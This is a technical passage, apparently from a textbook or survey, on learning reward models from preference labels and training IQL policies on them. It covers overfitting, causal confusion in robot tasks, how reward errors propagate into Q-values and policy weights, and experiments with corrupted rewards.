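A network that trains too briefly underfits because it stops before learning the pattern in the labels. One that trains too long overfits, reproducing quirks of the particular clips and the raters' mistakes. Hejna and Sadigh tested the effect on P-IQL by varying only the number of training steps for its reward model. Both errors lowered the final policy's score. The reward model easily underfitted on a walker dataset with 500 human labels and on a drawer-opening task with 500 scripted labels. It easily overfitted on another walker dataset with 100 human labels.

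The number of labels may explain part of this difference. The standard setting for the walker was 20,000 training steps with eight comparisons each, which uses every label about 1,600 times in a set of 100 and about 320 times in a set of 500. A training length copied from one dataset to another can therefore be far too long or too short.

Network size had similarly inconsistent effects. With 4,000 scripted labels, enlarging P-IQL's networks from 35 to 64 units per layer raised success at opening a drawer from 18% to 79% but lowered success at pressing a button from 99% to 43%. Hejna and Sadigh attribute the drop to overfitting on a simple task. But the value and policy networks were enlarged too, so these results do not show the effect of the reward model's size alone.

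The usual way to decide when to stop training is to hold out some labels and stop when the loss on them starts to rise. Because human labels are expensive, many experimenters instead train on all of them and stop once the model reproduces a chosen percentage. This is risky because a model can reach high training accuracy by memorising labels. If raters answer 10% of questions at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, about half of those answers are wrong, and even a perfect reward model would match only about 95% of the labels. A model could then reach a 97% threshold only by fitting some of the wrong labels.

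Accuracy also doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Once the model orders every labelled pair correctly, training can still lower the loss by scaling up all the rewards. Doubling the reward gap in a correctly ordered pair from 2 to 4 reduces its loss from 0.13 to 0.02, while accuracy stays at 100%. The stopping point therefore helps set the reward scale, which affects how strongly IQL favours better actions.

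### Order without size

The label for a pair shows which clip was better, but not by how much. Suppose each labelled clip shows only poor, middling or excellent behaviour throughout, and the rater never makes a mistake. Per-step rewards of 0, 1 and 10, respectively, fit the labels, and so do 0, 9 and 10. If a policy has to choose between three middling steps and two poor steps followed by an excellent one, the undiscounted totals are 3 and 10 with the first set of rewards but 27 and 10 with the second, so the better choice reverses.

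Raters' mistakes can supply the missing information. In the Bradley–Terry model, raters choose the better clip 62% of the time when the gap in reward is 0.5 and 88% when it is 2, so the gap can be calculated from how often they choose each clip. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited noisy comparisons of this kind, between clips of every length, are enough to recover the reward of every possible transition exactly. Error-free comparisons leave more ambiguity, as the example of the gamble showed. The proof requires the noise to follow the assumed formula and raters to judge each pair many times.

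Real datasets usually contain one label per pair, so they don't show how often raters would prefer one clip to the other. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains why standard reward models still learn something about the size of reward differences. A network tends to give similar clips similar scores, so it can pool the labels of similar pairs. If raters prefer the steadier hopper in seven out of ten similar comparisons, the network can learn a probability near 70% even though each label is only a 0 or a 1. How well this works depends on the network and on how many similar pairs the dataset contains. If a scripted teacher always picks the clip with the larger reward sum, even pooled labels give little information about the size of the difference, although labeling close pairs as ties adds some.

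In 2026, Yang and colleagues plotted a Bradley–Terry reward model's predictions against the true rewards for individual steps in tasks where a simulated two-legged walker has to run or flip. The true rewards were spread out, but the predictions bunched in the middle of the range, so very good and very bad steps received similar predicted rewards.

The mismatch in the plots is more than a change of scale, so the model did not simply shrink all differences by the same proportion. One plausible cause is difficulty with credit assignment. When a model cannot identify which of 200 steps led to the preference, it can lower its loss by spreading the credit over many of them, as in the even split between gripping and lifting. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

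They tested the effect on behaviour, averaging over five seeds. Policies chosen with the predicted rewards earned substantially lower returns than policies chosen with the true ones. Instead of IQL, the test used a learner that had already learned a general representation of the environment from the recordings and used the rewards only to select a behaviour. The distortion can therefore lower returns, but the test does not show how much it would lower them for P-IQL.

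### Features that accompany good behaviour

A reward model can also predict preferences well by relying on the wrong feature, which researchers call causal confusion. If the hopper happened to lean forward whenever it moved fast, a model could reward the leaning instead of the speed. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studies the problem in three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

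They made sure the reward model had plenty of good labels. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward, then recorded it while replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. The largest training set contained every pair from 324 recordings, 52,326 comparisons in all, with error-free labels based on the true reward. The test set contained 1,770 comparisons from 60 other recordings. They then trained policies in the simulator for a million steps on either the learned or the true reward. The table gives averages over three seeds.

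| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward performed worse than the policy trained on the true reward but scored higher under the learned reward, so the policy learner did not cause the poor performance. In Reacher, the scores under the learned reward were 45.0 and 3.4, respectively.

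The Reacher policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. In the training recordings, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, so the model learned a small positive weight on speed. That weight hardly affected its predictions for ordinary recordings, but spinning raised the speed so much that the speed term dominated the total predicted reward.

The feeding robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In almost every training recording, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further back also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model had learned to reward moving the spoon further back. Its test accuracy was high because the spoon also approached from the front in the test recordings.

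More comparisons helped in some tasks. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326, while itch scratching stayed near zero. Removing inputs that did not affect the true reward greatly improved Reacher but did not fix feeding, where the model misused the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward. Itch scratching improved considerably only when Tien and colleagues gave the model an input recording whether the robot had just scratched successfully. The model could have worked this out by combining its existing inputs, but it had not learned to do so.

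Noisy labels made the problem worse, even when the noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula. Fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong and held-out accuracy stayed high, but the policies did much worse. This is consistent with the proof by Skalse and colleagues, which assumes that every pair is compared an unlimited number of times.

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, is less vulnerable. Its learned reward was badly wrong with 780 comparisons but roughly matched the true reward with 7,140 or more. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward depending almost entirely on forward speed, which the model receives as an input. The hopper and walker rewards also depend largely on forward speed, so these benchmarks may understate the problem for tasks with more complicated goals.

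Tien and colleagues also used policy learners other than IQL, with SAC for Reacher and PPO for the other two tasks. Both are online algorithms and can try actions that no recording contains. IQL imitates recorded actions, so it could not have discovered high-speed spinning from recordings that contain none. The results show how a reward model can go wrong, but the damage would probably be smaller, or at least different, with IQL.

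In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks to provoke the same failure. In three of them, the agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal usually has the same position or colour during training, but this can change in the test.

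Chen and colleagues fitted the reward models offline, then trained the policies online with PPO, not IQL. Results varied widely across the five seeds. In a task where the agent must cross a row of lava, standard preference learning had a mean return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. They found that performance depended mainly on how many of the five reward models had learned the spurious goal. The mean therefore combines successful and failed runs, and may not be typical of either. Their method, which sorts recordings into a ranked list, had a mean return of 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0, although the statistical evidence for its advantage across the tasks was fairly weak.

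*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) addresses the ambiguity by collecting the rater's reasons along with each choice. A rater who writes "the spoon reached the mouth" rules out explanations that the choice alone leaves open.

### Missing and estimated inputs

In the examples so far, the reward model received the information it needed. Tien and colleagues also ran the feeding task without giving the reward model the food's location. Success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it could not observe the food either. Inputs that are sufficient for acting well may therefore be insufficient for learning the reward, which leaves the reward model misspecified.

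One response is to estimate the missing information from what the robot has observed so far. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analysed a reward model that takes beliefs as input, where a belief assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. A learned model of the environment updates the belief after every action and observation. Any error in the environment model distorts the beliefs, which in turn distorts the clip scores and the fitted reward.

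They split the resulting bound on the reward error into a part that shrinks with more comparisons, a part caused by the inaccurate environment model, and a part caused by the regularisation that keeps the fit stable. Extra labels reduce only the first. The second need not keep growing over a long clip, because new observations can correct old mistakes. If the environment model adds an error of at most $c$ at each step, and a fraction $\alpha < 1$ of the previous error carries over, the expected belief error after $t$ steps is at most

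$$c\,\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}$$

It never exceeds $2c$ when $\alpha = 0.5$, but can reach $20c$ when $\alpha = 0.95$. Zolnouri and Cayci proved such a bound under strong assumptions about how quickly the influence of the environment's past fades. They tested their theory on synthetic problems and left policy training for later work.

### What to inspect before training a policy

Held-out accuracy is the simplest check. It requires labels that were not used for training or for choosing when to stop, preferably on clips from recordings that the training pairs did not use. Small test sets give imprecise estimates. If a model's real accuracy is 80%, a test on 20 labels has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the measured accuracy could easily be 70% or 90%. Low accuracy on a large enough test set points to underfitting, overfitting or inconsistent raters. High accuracy rules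 out some of these problems but, as the Reacher result shows, does not guarantee a good policy.

On benchmarks, the experimenter can also compare predicted and true rewards step by step. A scatter plot is more informative than a single correlation because it shows where values bunch together and whether errors concentrate among the best or worst steps. The result also depends on which states are compared. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards with EPIC, a metric unaffected by differences in scale and potential-based shaping. On the states in the training recordings, a reward for a feeding task was closer to the truth when fitted to noisy labels than when fitted to clean ones (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that policies visited during training, the reward fitted to noisy labels was further from the truth (0.164 against 0.130).

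A low plain correlation with the true reward is not always a bad sign, because a model fitted to regret-based choices approximates the optimal advantage instead.

Outside benchmarks, experimenters have no true reward to compare with, but they can train several reward models from different initial weights and see where their predictions differ. A large difference at a step suggests that the labels do not determine its reward. In the cube example, some models might reward gripping and others lifting. This comparison could also help in Chen and colleagues' lava task, because only some of the reward models had learned the wrong goal.

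Agreement among the models is weaker evidence because they can all make the same mistake. If every model splits the credit evenly between gripping and lifting, they will agree and still produce an arm that never lifts the cube. Models trained on the same front-facing feeding recordings may also share a mistake.

Checking how the predicted reward responds to each input can expose a shared mistake of this kind. At every step of a recording, Tien and colleagues calculated the gradient, which indicates whether a small increase in an input raises or lowers the predicted reward. In the feeding task, moving the spoon further back should raise the reward until the spoon reaches the mouth, then lower it. But the learned reward's gradient for this movement stayed positive almost throughout, even when the spoon was behind the person's head.

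## Training IQL on the learned reward: how errors reach the policy

IQL trains networks for V, Q and the policy on the relabelled dataset. The predicted reward appears in only one of the three loss functions, but an error in it can reach every network because each is trained on another's output.

### The three updates

The update for V compares a state's value with the Q-values of the actions recorded there. Kostrikov and colleagues use a lopsided squared loss:

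$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\,\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(Q(s,a)<V(s))\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.7$, a Q-value above V has a weight of 0.7 and one below V has a weight of 0.3, so V settles above the mean. It settles at the $\tau$-expectile, the point where the weighted distances to the Q-values above and below it balance. At $\tau = 0.5$ the expectile is the mean, and V is the value of the behaviour in the recordings. As $\tau$ approaches 1, V approaches the Q-value of the best recorded action.

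The update for Q turns the Bellman equation into a regression, and this is where the learned reward enters:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(\hat r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Kostrikov and colleagues kept these two losses separate because a bad action sometimes leads to a good state by luck, and a value function fitted to single outcomes would rate that action too highly. The loss for Q averages over an action's outcomes, which removes the effect of luck, and the loss for V then gives more weight to the better actions. Averaging does not remove errors in the learned reward, because the reward model predicts the same wrong number whenever the same state and action occur. The error therefore looks like a real difference between actions.

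The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with a weight that depends on each action's advantage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how selective the imitation is, and at $\beta = 0$ the policy copies all actions in the dataset equally. Kostrikov and colleagues used $\tau = 0.7$ and $\beta = 3$ for the hopper and the other running robots, and $\tau = 0.9$ and $\beta = 10$ for the four-legged robot in a maze. They also trained two Q networks, used the smaller of their two estimates, and capped each imitation weight at 100. Training Q and V doesn't involve the policy, so the policy's errors never feed back into them.

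### From reward errors to errors in Q

Let $e(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)$ be the error in the learned reward. For any fixed policy, let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the difference between its Q-value under the learned reward and its Q-value under the true one. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

$$\Delta(s,a) = e(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation again, with the error in place of the reward. Substituting it into itself over and over gives

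$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t e(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The error in Q is therefore the discounted sum of all the reward errors that the policy will meet. If no single error is larger than $\varepsilon$, then

$$|\Delta(s,a)| \le \varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, reward errors of at most $\varepsilon$ per step can shift Q by at most $100\,\varepsilon$. The shift is that large only if the error at every step has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign.

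Reward errors that are independent from step to step mostly cancel. If each has a standard deviation of 1, their discounted sum has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, or about 7 for $\gamma = 0.99$. But a reward network's errors depend on the state and action, so a hopper that repeats its stride also repeats the errors. If the predicted reward for one pose is 0.1 too high and the hopper spends one step in ten in that pose, Q is about 1 too high throughout the stride.

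The errors in the bunched reward predictions that Yang, Hsu and colleagues plotted in 2026 would add up in a similar way. If the model underrates every very good step, a policy that takes such steps gets slightly too little reward for each one.

When a reward model credits the wrong action, its errors cancel in some states and remain in others. The robot arm's reward model gives gripping the 2 points that belong to lifting, so its errors are +2 for the grip and −2 for the lift. Before the grip, at $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted errors sum to 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so Q is almost right. Once the arm holds the cube, only the −2 is still to come, so Q is 2 too low for lifting.

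Hejna and Sadigh proved that, for a fixed policy, each reward function has its own Q-function. Rearranging the Bellman equation recovers the reward exactly:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

A reward error therefore always changes Q somewhere. Whether it matters depends on whether it changes the comparison between actions.

### Overestimation from the expectile

The derivation above held the policy fixed, but IQL's V gives more weight to actions with higher Q-values. Some of those Q-values are high only because the reward model overestimated the reward.

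Take two equally good actions that the recordings contain equally often. The reward model overrates one by 1 and underrates the other by 1, so their Q-values lie 1 above and 1 below the correct value. If V is too high by $m$, the two sides of the loss balance when

$$\tau\,(1-m) = (1-\tau)\,(1+m) \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 2\tau-1$$

The two errors cancel at $\tau = 0.5$, but V is 0.4 too high at $\tau = 0.7$ and 0.8 too high at $\tau = 0.9$.

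If the same thing happens at every step, each state also inherits the overestimate of the next one. The total bias $b$ satisfies $b = (2\tau-1)+\gamma b$, so

$$b = \frac{2\tau-1}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\tau = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, V is 40 too high, although the reward errors average zero.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main lesson of IQL is that a learner can improve on the recorded behaviour without maximising over actions the data don't support. This removes one source of overestimation, unfounded value estimates for unseen actions, but it doesn't remove errors in the learned reward, which affect the recorded actions that IQL still compares. Taking the smaller of two Q estimates doesn't remove this bias either, because both networks train on the same wrong rewards.

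The figure of 40 illustrates the mechanism and is probably far higher than what occurs on the benchmarks. Recordings of continuous movement seldom contain the same state twice, so V's network compares actions only across states it treats as similar. A reward network also tends to make similar errors for similar actions, and errors that two actions share don't cause this effect.

A bias in V that is the same in every state does not change the policy. If V is 40 too high everywhere, every action's Q-value rises by 0.99 × 40 = 39.6 and the ranking stays the same. Actions that end the episode are an exception, because no next state follows them. An uneven bias does change the ranking. Suppose a short hop leads to states that the labels cover well, and a long leap leads to states where the reward model errs by +1 or −1 and V is 40 too high. The leap's Q-value is then 39.6 too high, while the short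 hop's is correct. IQL therefore prefers the leap because the reward model is unreliable there, even though its errors average zero.

*OPRIDE* (2026) also describes how exploiting errors in the learned reward inflates value estimates and worsens the policy. It lowers the discount factor for recorded steps where value estimates vary most. In the formulas above, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the largest possible error in Q from 100 to 20 times the largest reward error.

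### Small differences become large weights

The policy update passes the advantage through an exponential. At $\beta = 3$, an error of 1 in an action's advantage changes its weight by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. At $\beta = 0.5$, which Kostrikov and colleagues used for a robot hand and a simulated kitchen, the factor is 1.6. (An error of 1 is large or small only in relation to the reward scale, which the experimenter chooses.)

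For two actions in the same state, V cancels, and the ratio of their weights is $\exp(\beta(Q_1-Q_2))$ unless either weight reaches the cap. Suppose the recordings contain both actions equally often and the better one's true Q-value is higher by 1. At $\beta = 3$, the better action receives 95% of the weight. If the reward model's errors raise the worse action's Q-value by 1, the two actions receive equal weight, and if they raise it by 2, the better action receives 5%.

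The same error has little effect when one action is clearly better. With a true gap of 4, raising the worse action's value by 1 still leaves the better action with more than 99.9% of the weight. Reward errors therefore harm the policy most where the recorded actions are close in value.

The cap of 100 on the weights limits how much a badly overrated action can dominate, but at $\beta = 3$ it only takes effect once the advantage exceeds about 1.5. Underrated actions have no such protection, and a good action whose advantage is estimated 1 too low loses 95% of its weight.

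Wrong weights can also produce actions that aren't in the recorded data. The policy in IQL is usually a bell curve centred on a single action, and training moves that centre towards the weighted average of the recorded actions. If one recorded action drives a joint forwards at full power (+1) and the other drives it backwards (−1), weights of 95% and 5% give an average of 0.9. Equal weights give 0, and the joint doesn't move. IQL never evaluates unseen actions during training, but its policy can still take them afterwards.

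### Optimistic trajectory stitching

Value-based learners can find a route that nobody recorded by joining the first part of one recording to the last part of another. The maze tasks depend on this, which is called stitching, because few or no recordings lead efficiently from the start to the goal. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) argues that stitching also makes these learners vulnerable to errors in the learned reward, because an overrated step can make a bad join look attractive. The paper calls this "optimistic trajectory stitching".

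The example has six states. An agent starts in state 1 or 2, passes through 3 or 4, and ends in 5 or 6. The step from 4 to 5 has a true reward of 2, but the reward model predicts 3. The other rewards in the table are filled in with numbers that fit the original description.

| Route | In the recordings | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 → 5 | yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 → 4 → 6 | yes | 1 | 1 |
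| 2 → 4 → 5 | yes | 4 | 5 |
| 2 → 4 → 6 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 1 → 4 → 5 | no | 3 | 4 |

The predicted returns rank the four recorded routes correctly, so every error-free comparison between them agrees with the reward model. The error matters only when the learner builds the fifth route. From state 1, the best route goes through state 3, but the predicted return is higher through state 4.

Whether IQL makes this mistake depends on $\tau$. In state 4, the two recorded actions have predicted values of 3 and 0. If they are equally common, V there is $3\tau$. The step from 1 to 4 is worth 1, so its Q-value without discounting is $1+3\tau$, which exceeds the better route's 3.5 only if $\tau$ is above 0.83. IQL therefore chooses the better route at 0.7 and the worse one at 0.9. Lowering $\tau$ would avoid the mistake here, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that the maze tasks need a high value.

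If most of the damage came from joining parts of trajectories badly, a learner that seldom joins them should do better with the same kind of learned reward. Tu and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent states and actions and the return still to be collected. On six robot-hand datasets, it averaged 41.3 and P-IQL averaged 38.1. On nine datasets of running robots, it averaged 67.5 and P-IQL averaged 73.3, though those P-IQL scores came from another research group.

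With the true reward, Kostrikov and colleagues reported averages of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 76.9 for IQL on the same nine tasks. Across these separate experiments, the sequence model lost about 7 points with a learned reward and IQL lost about 4, whereas the stitching account predicts that IQL would lose more. Tu and colleagues got better results by combining a sequence model with Q-learning, which fits their account, but their method also changes how the rewards are normalised. The toy example proves that bad stitching can happen, but the benchmark scores are little evidence that it is P-IQL's main problem.

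### Wrong rewards and unstable training

A misspecified reward need not make training unstable. Offline relabelling happens only once, so IQL has a stationary problem with a definite solution for each value of $\tau$. If the updates were exact, every full sweep through the states would multiply the distance to that solution by at most $\gamma$, whether the rewards were right or wrong. A robot arm trained on a reward for gripping could therefore fail to lift the cube in every rerun, with smooth training curves and almost no variance across seeds.

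The cascade of errors that Hejna and Sadigh describe can produce seed variance only if each run trains its own reward model, with its own errors, or if runs respond differently to the same errors. IQL's exponential weights make both plausible where two actions are nearly tied. But differences between retrained reward models may come from estimation error or non-identifiability as easily as from misspecification. Misspecification that leads every retrained model to prefer the same wrong action makes the reruns more alike.

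Neural networks only approximate Bellman updates, which introduces errors even with the true reward. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these errors accumulate over repeated updates, and that an offline learner collects no new data to correct them. IQL is also sensitive to its settings. In an offline benchmark without preference data, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high $\tau$ lowered IQL's total score by 16.2% and that leaving out reward normalisation lowered it by 17.2%. An unstable or poor P-IQL result is therefore weak evidence about the reward model unless a run with the true reward does better.

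Many preference-based methods alternate between updating the reward model and updating the policy, so the Q-values at any moment partly reflect an older reward. Suppose an update raises every predicted reward by 0.1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct Q-values rise by 10 in a task that never ends. After 100 full sweeps, up to 37% of that gap remains. If the reward model changes again before the gap closes, the target for the Q-values shifts before they have reached it. P-IQL avoids this instability by relabelling only once.

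### IQL with corrupted rewards

The most direct evidence on how IQL handles bad rewards comes from experiments that deliberately corrupt the true rewards. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) corrupted the reward in 30% of the steps in recordings of three running robots. In one condition they replaced it with a random number between −30 and 30, because they had noticed that smaller noise did little harm. In another they reversed its sign. They trained each learner with four seeds and tested it on the uncorrupted task.

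The table shows their scores averaged over the three robots. CQL (Conservative Q-Learning) is a value-based method that lowers the Q-values of unseen actions. The first row uses Kostrikov and colleagues' results with intact rewards, so small differences from the other rows may come from the implementation.

| Rewards | IQL | CQL | Decision Transformer | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.9 | 72.6 | 62.0 | 26.9 |
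| 30% random | 59.1 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 23.8 |
| 30% sign reversed | 57.8 | 38.3 | 56.8 | 23.8 |

IQL lost less than a fifth of its score in either condition. EDAC, which trains many Q networks and assigns lower values to actions on which their estimates differ, averaged only 15.2 with random rewards.

IQL was less resilient when the researchers reversed the sign of the corrupted rewards and also doubled their size. Its score fell from 73.5 to 22.9 on the walker and from 57.3 to 24.7 on the hopper.

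Averaging probably explains much of the pattern. A Q network fitted with a squared loss tends towards the average reward of similar steps. The corrupted steps were random, so similar steps kept their true reward $r$ 70% of the time. When the other 30% have their sign reversed, the average is 0.7$r$ − 0.3$r$ = 0.4$r$, which is weaker but still ranks actions correctly. When the reversed rewards are also doubled, the average falls to 0.7$r$ − 0.6$r$ = 0.1$r$, which is small relative to the noise.

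If a reward model overrates a leaning hopper, it overrates every similar leaning hopper in the dataset, so its errors don't average out as random ones do. Random corruption is much more like noisy measurement than misspecification, so results from randomly corrupted rewards probably overstate how well IQL copes with a learned reward.

The mazes, where a four-legged robot is rewarded only for reaching the goal, were much harder. When the researchers randomised 20% of the rewards, IQL scored 12.4 and 8.3 in two medium-sized mazes and about 1 in two large ones, while CQL scored 0 in all four. When they corrupted the recorded actions instead, IQL scored between 33 and 66. This much reward noise swamps a rare reward, and the learner has to propagate what remains of the signal back over many steps.

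Yang, Zhong and colleagues tested which part of IQL made it robust by removing its components one at a time on the hopper and walker tasks, using data with some corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states. Removing the expectile lowered the scores. Replacing the weighted imitation with a policy trained to maximize Q directly lowered them to nearly zero, well below those of plain imitation. A policy that imitates recorded actions can still choose the wrong ones, but it does not search for actions that exploit errors in Q.

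This also means that IQL can score well despite bad rewards if the recorded behavior is good, so a high score doesn't show that the rewards are accurate. On datasets in which half of the data came from an expert, IQL averaged 94.2 with 30% random rewards, close to the 95.9 that Kostrikov and colleagues reported with intact rewards.

In the same experiments, exploding Q-values resulted from corrupted next states. On the hopper, corrupting the rewards hardly changed the distribution of the targets that Q learns from. Corrupting the next states gave that distribution many extreme values, and the Q-values could then diverge towards large negative numbers. IQL's hopper score fell to 1.3 with corrupted next states, compared with 69.7 with random rewards.

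Yang, Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on the return that IQL loses to corruption. Besides ordinary imitation error, it contains the term

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $M$ measures coverage, $N$ is the number of recorded steps and $\zeta$ is the total amount of corruption. The term vanishes for large datasets if $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $N$. With a learned reward, the term doesn't vanish because the model makes errors on new recordings too, so $\zeta$ grows in proportion to $N$.

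The constants are also so large that at $\gamma = 0.99$, even with perfect coverage, this term is smaller than the largest possible return only if the average reward error is below roughly 0.00001. The proof assumes that IQL has already found the correct optimal V, so corruption enters only at the last step, and the errors that accumulate in V in the expectile example are left out.

The same 2023 paper introduced Robust IQL, which tries to reduce the influence of corrupted entries by normalising the states, using a loss that is less sensitive to extreme targets, and taking a low estimate from several Q networks. On the running robots, it averaged 70.5 with random rewards and 65.0 with reversed ones. In the four mazes with random rewards, it scored between 20 and 61.

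*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) adapted the Decision Transformer to corrupted data, partly by correcting suspicious entries during training. In *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave less weight to data with high uncertainty and reported clear gains over earlier methods. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) raised Robust IQL's score on one HalfCheetah dataset from 26.0 to 33.7, although that dataset had corrupted observations and intact rewards.

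Several of these methods rely on bad entries standing out from their neighbours. But a reward model's errors usually vary smoothly from one state to the next, so a Q network can fit them closely with no sign of uncertainty. None of these experiments used rewards fitted to preferences, so the gains may not carry over.

### Other learners on the same rewards

CQL and IQL both guard against overestimating the value of unseen actions. According to *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), CQL penalises the Q-values of such actions, while IQL never uses them. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that later work found CQL more pessimistic than necessary, and that IQL lets the experimenter tune the degree of pessimism.

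Neither CQL nor IQL is pessimistic about the reward itself. If the reward model overrates a recorded action, neither CQL's penalty on unseen actions nor IQL's expectile corrects the error. CQL's penalty must also outweigh whatever values the Q network extrapolates from the wrong rewards. CQL's results under corruption were less even than IQL's. With reversed signs, CQL scored 67.0 on the walker and −1.7 on HalfCheetah, while IQL scored 73.5 and 42.6.

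TD3+BC, from Fujimoto and Gu, trains the policy to choose actions with high Q-values and penalises it for straying from the recorded actions, so unlike IQL it queries actions outside the dataset. With the true reward, it averages 75.3 on the nine running tasks, about the same as IQL's 76.9. With a reward learned from human preferences, TD3+BC averaged 51.9 and IQL 73.3, according to scores that Tu and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark. Avoiding unseen actions may account for much of that difference, but reward scale also contributed. When Tu and colleagues normalised the predictions of several reward models before averaging them, TD3+BC rose to 64.1, while IQL gained only one point.

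Sequence models such as the Decision Transformer don't bootstrap, or use one estimated value to train another. They sum the predicted rewards from each step to the end of the recording and learn which actions went with a high total. These sums aren't discounted, so a reward error of 0.1 at every step adds up to 100 over 1,000 steps. But errors accumulate only along recorded trajectories, and the model has no expectile that favours overrated actions.

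When the robot arm earns points for gripping the cube, IQL can combine separate recordings to learn an endless loop of gripping and letting go. A sequence model wouldn't learn that loop from recordings that don't contain it. But once the arm holds the cube, lifting it and letting it go both lead to a predicted total of 0, so the sequence model copies whichever is more common in the recordings.

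## Setting the zero point and scale of the learned reward

IQL treats the relabelled rewards as exact numbers, but preference labels don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale and only loosely determine how large the rewards are. Changing the zero point or the scale doesn't affect which of two clips the reward model favours, but it can change the policy.

### A constant that cancels

As the hopper example showed, adding a constant $c$ to every reward doesn't change the predicted preferences. In a comparison between two clips of $T$ steps, both partial returns rise by $cT$, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only their difference:

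$$\Big(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+cT\Big)-\Big(\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)+cT\Big)=\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)$$

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the preference loss when the compared segments are the same length, however many labels there are. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes the same property for language models. The constant does no harm when each response gets a single score and counts as a single decision, but a robot receives it at every step.

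The constant $c$ cancels only when the two clips have equal lengths. If one clip had 100 steps and the other 60, the difference would change by $40c$, and the labels would carry some information about $c$. The standard benchmarks compare clips of equal length.

The constant added to the learned reward therefore depends on training details. The last layer of a reward network usually adds a bias term to every prediction. If nothing follows that layer, the bias cancels in every comparison and its gradient is zero. It then keeps its initial value unless weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Fitting the differences can still shift the average prediction through the other weights. A bounded output layer limits how far the rewards can drift but still lets them be mostly positive or mostly negative. Two seeds can thus produce reward models with the same loss but different constants, which may cause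 some of the variance between seeds in tasks where episodes can end early.

### Paying the agent to continue or to stop

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the constant adds

$$c\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

to the discounted return. With $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 10 for an episode of 1,000 steps and about 4 for one of 50 steps. The agent gains 6 by making the episode last, whatever it does in the meantime. With $c = -0.1$ it loses 6 by continuing, so it has a reason to stop early. If all episodes have the same length, or never end, every policy gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

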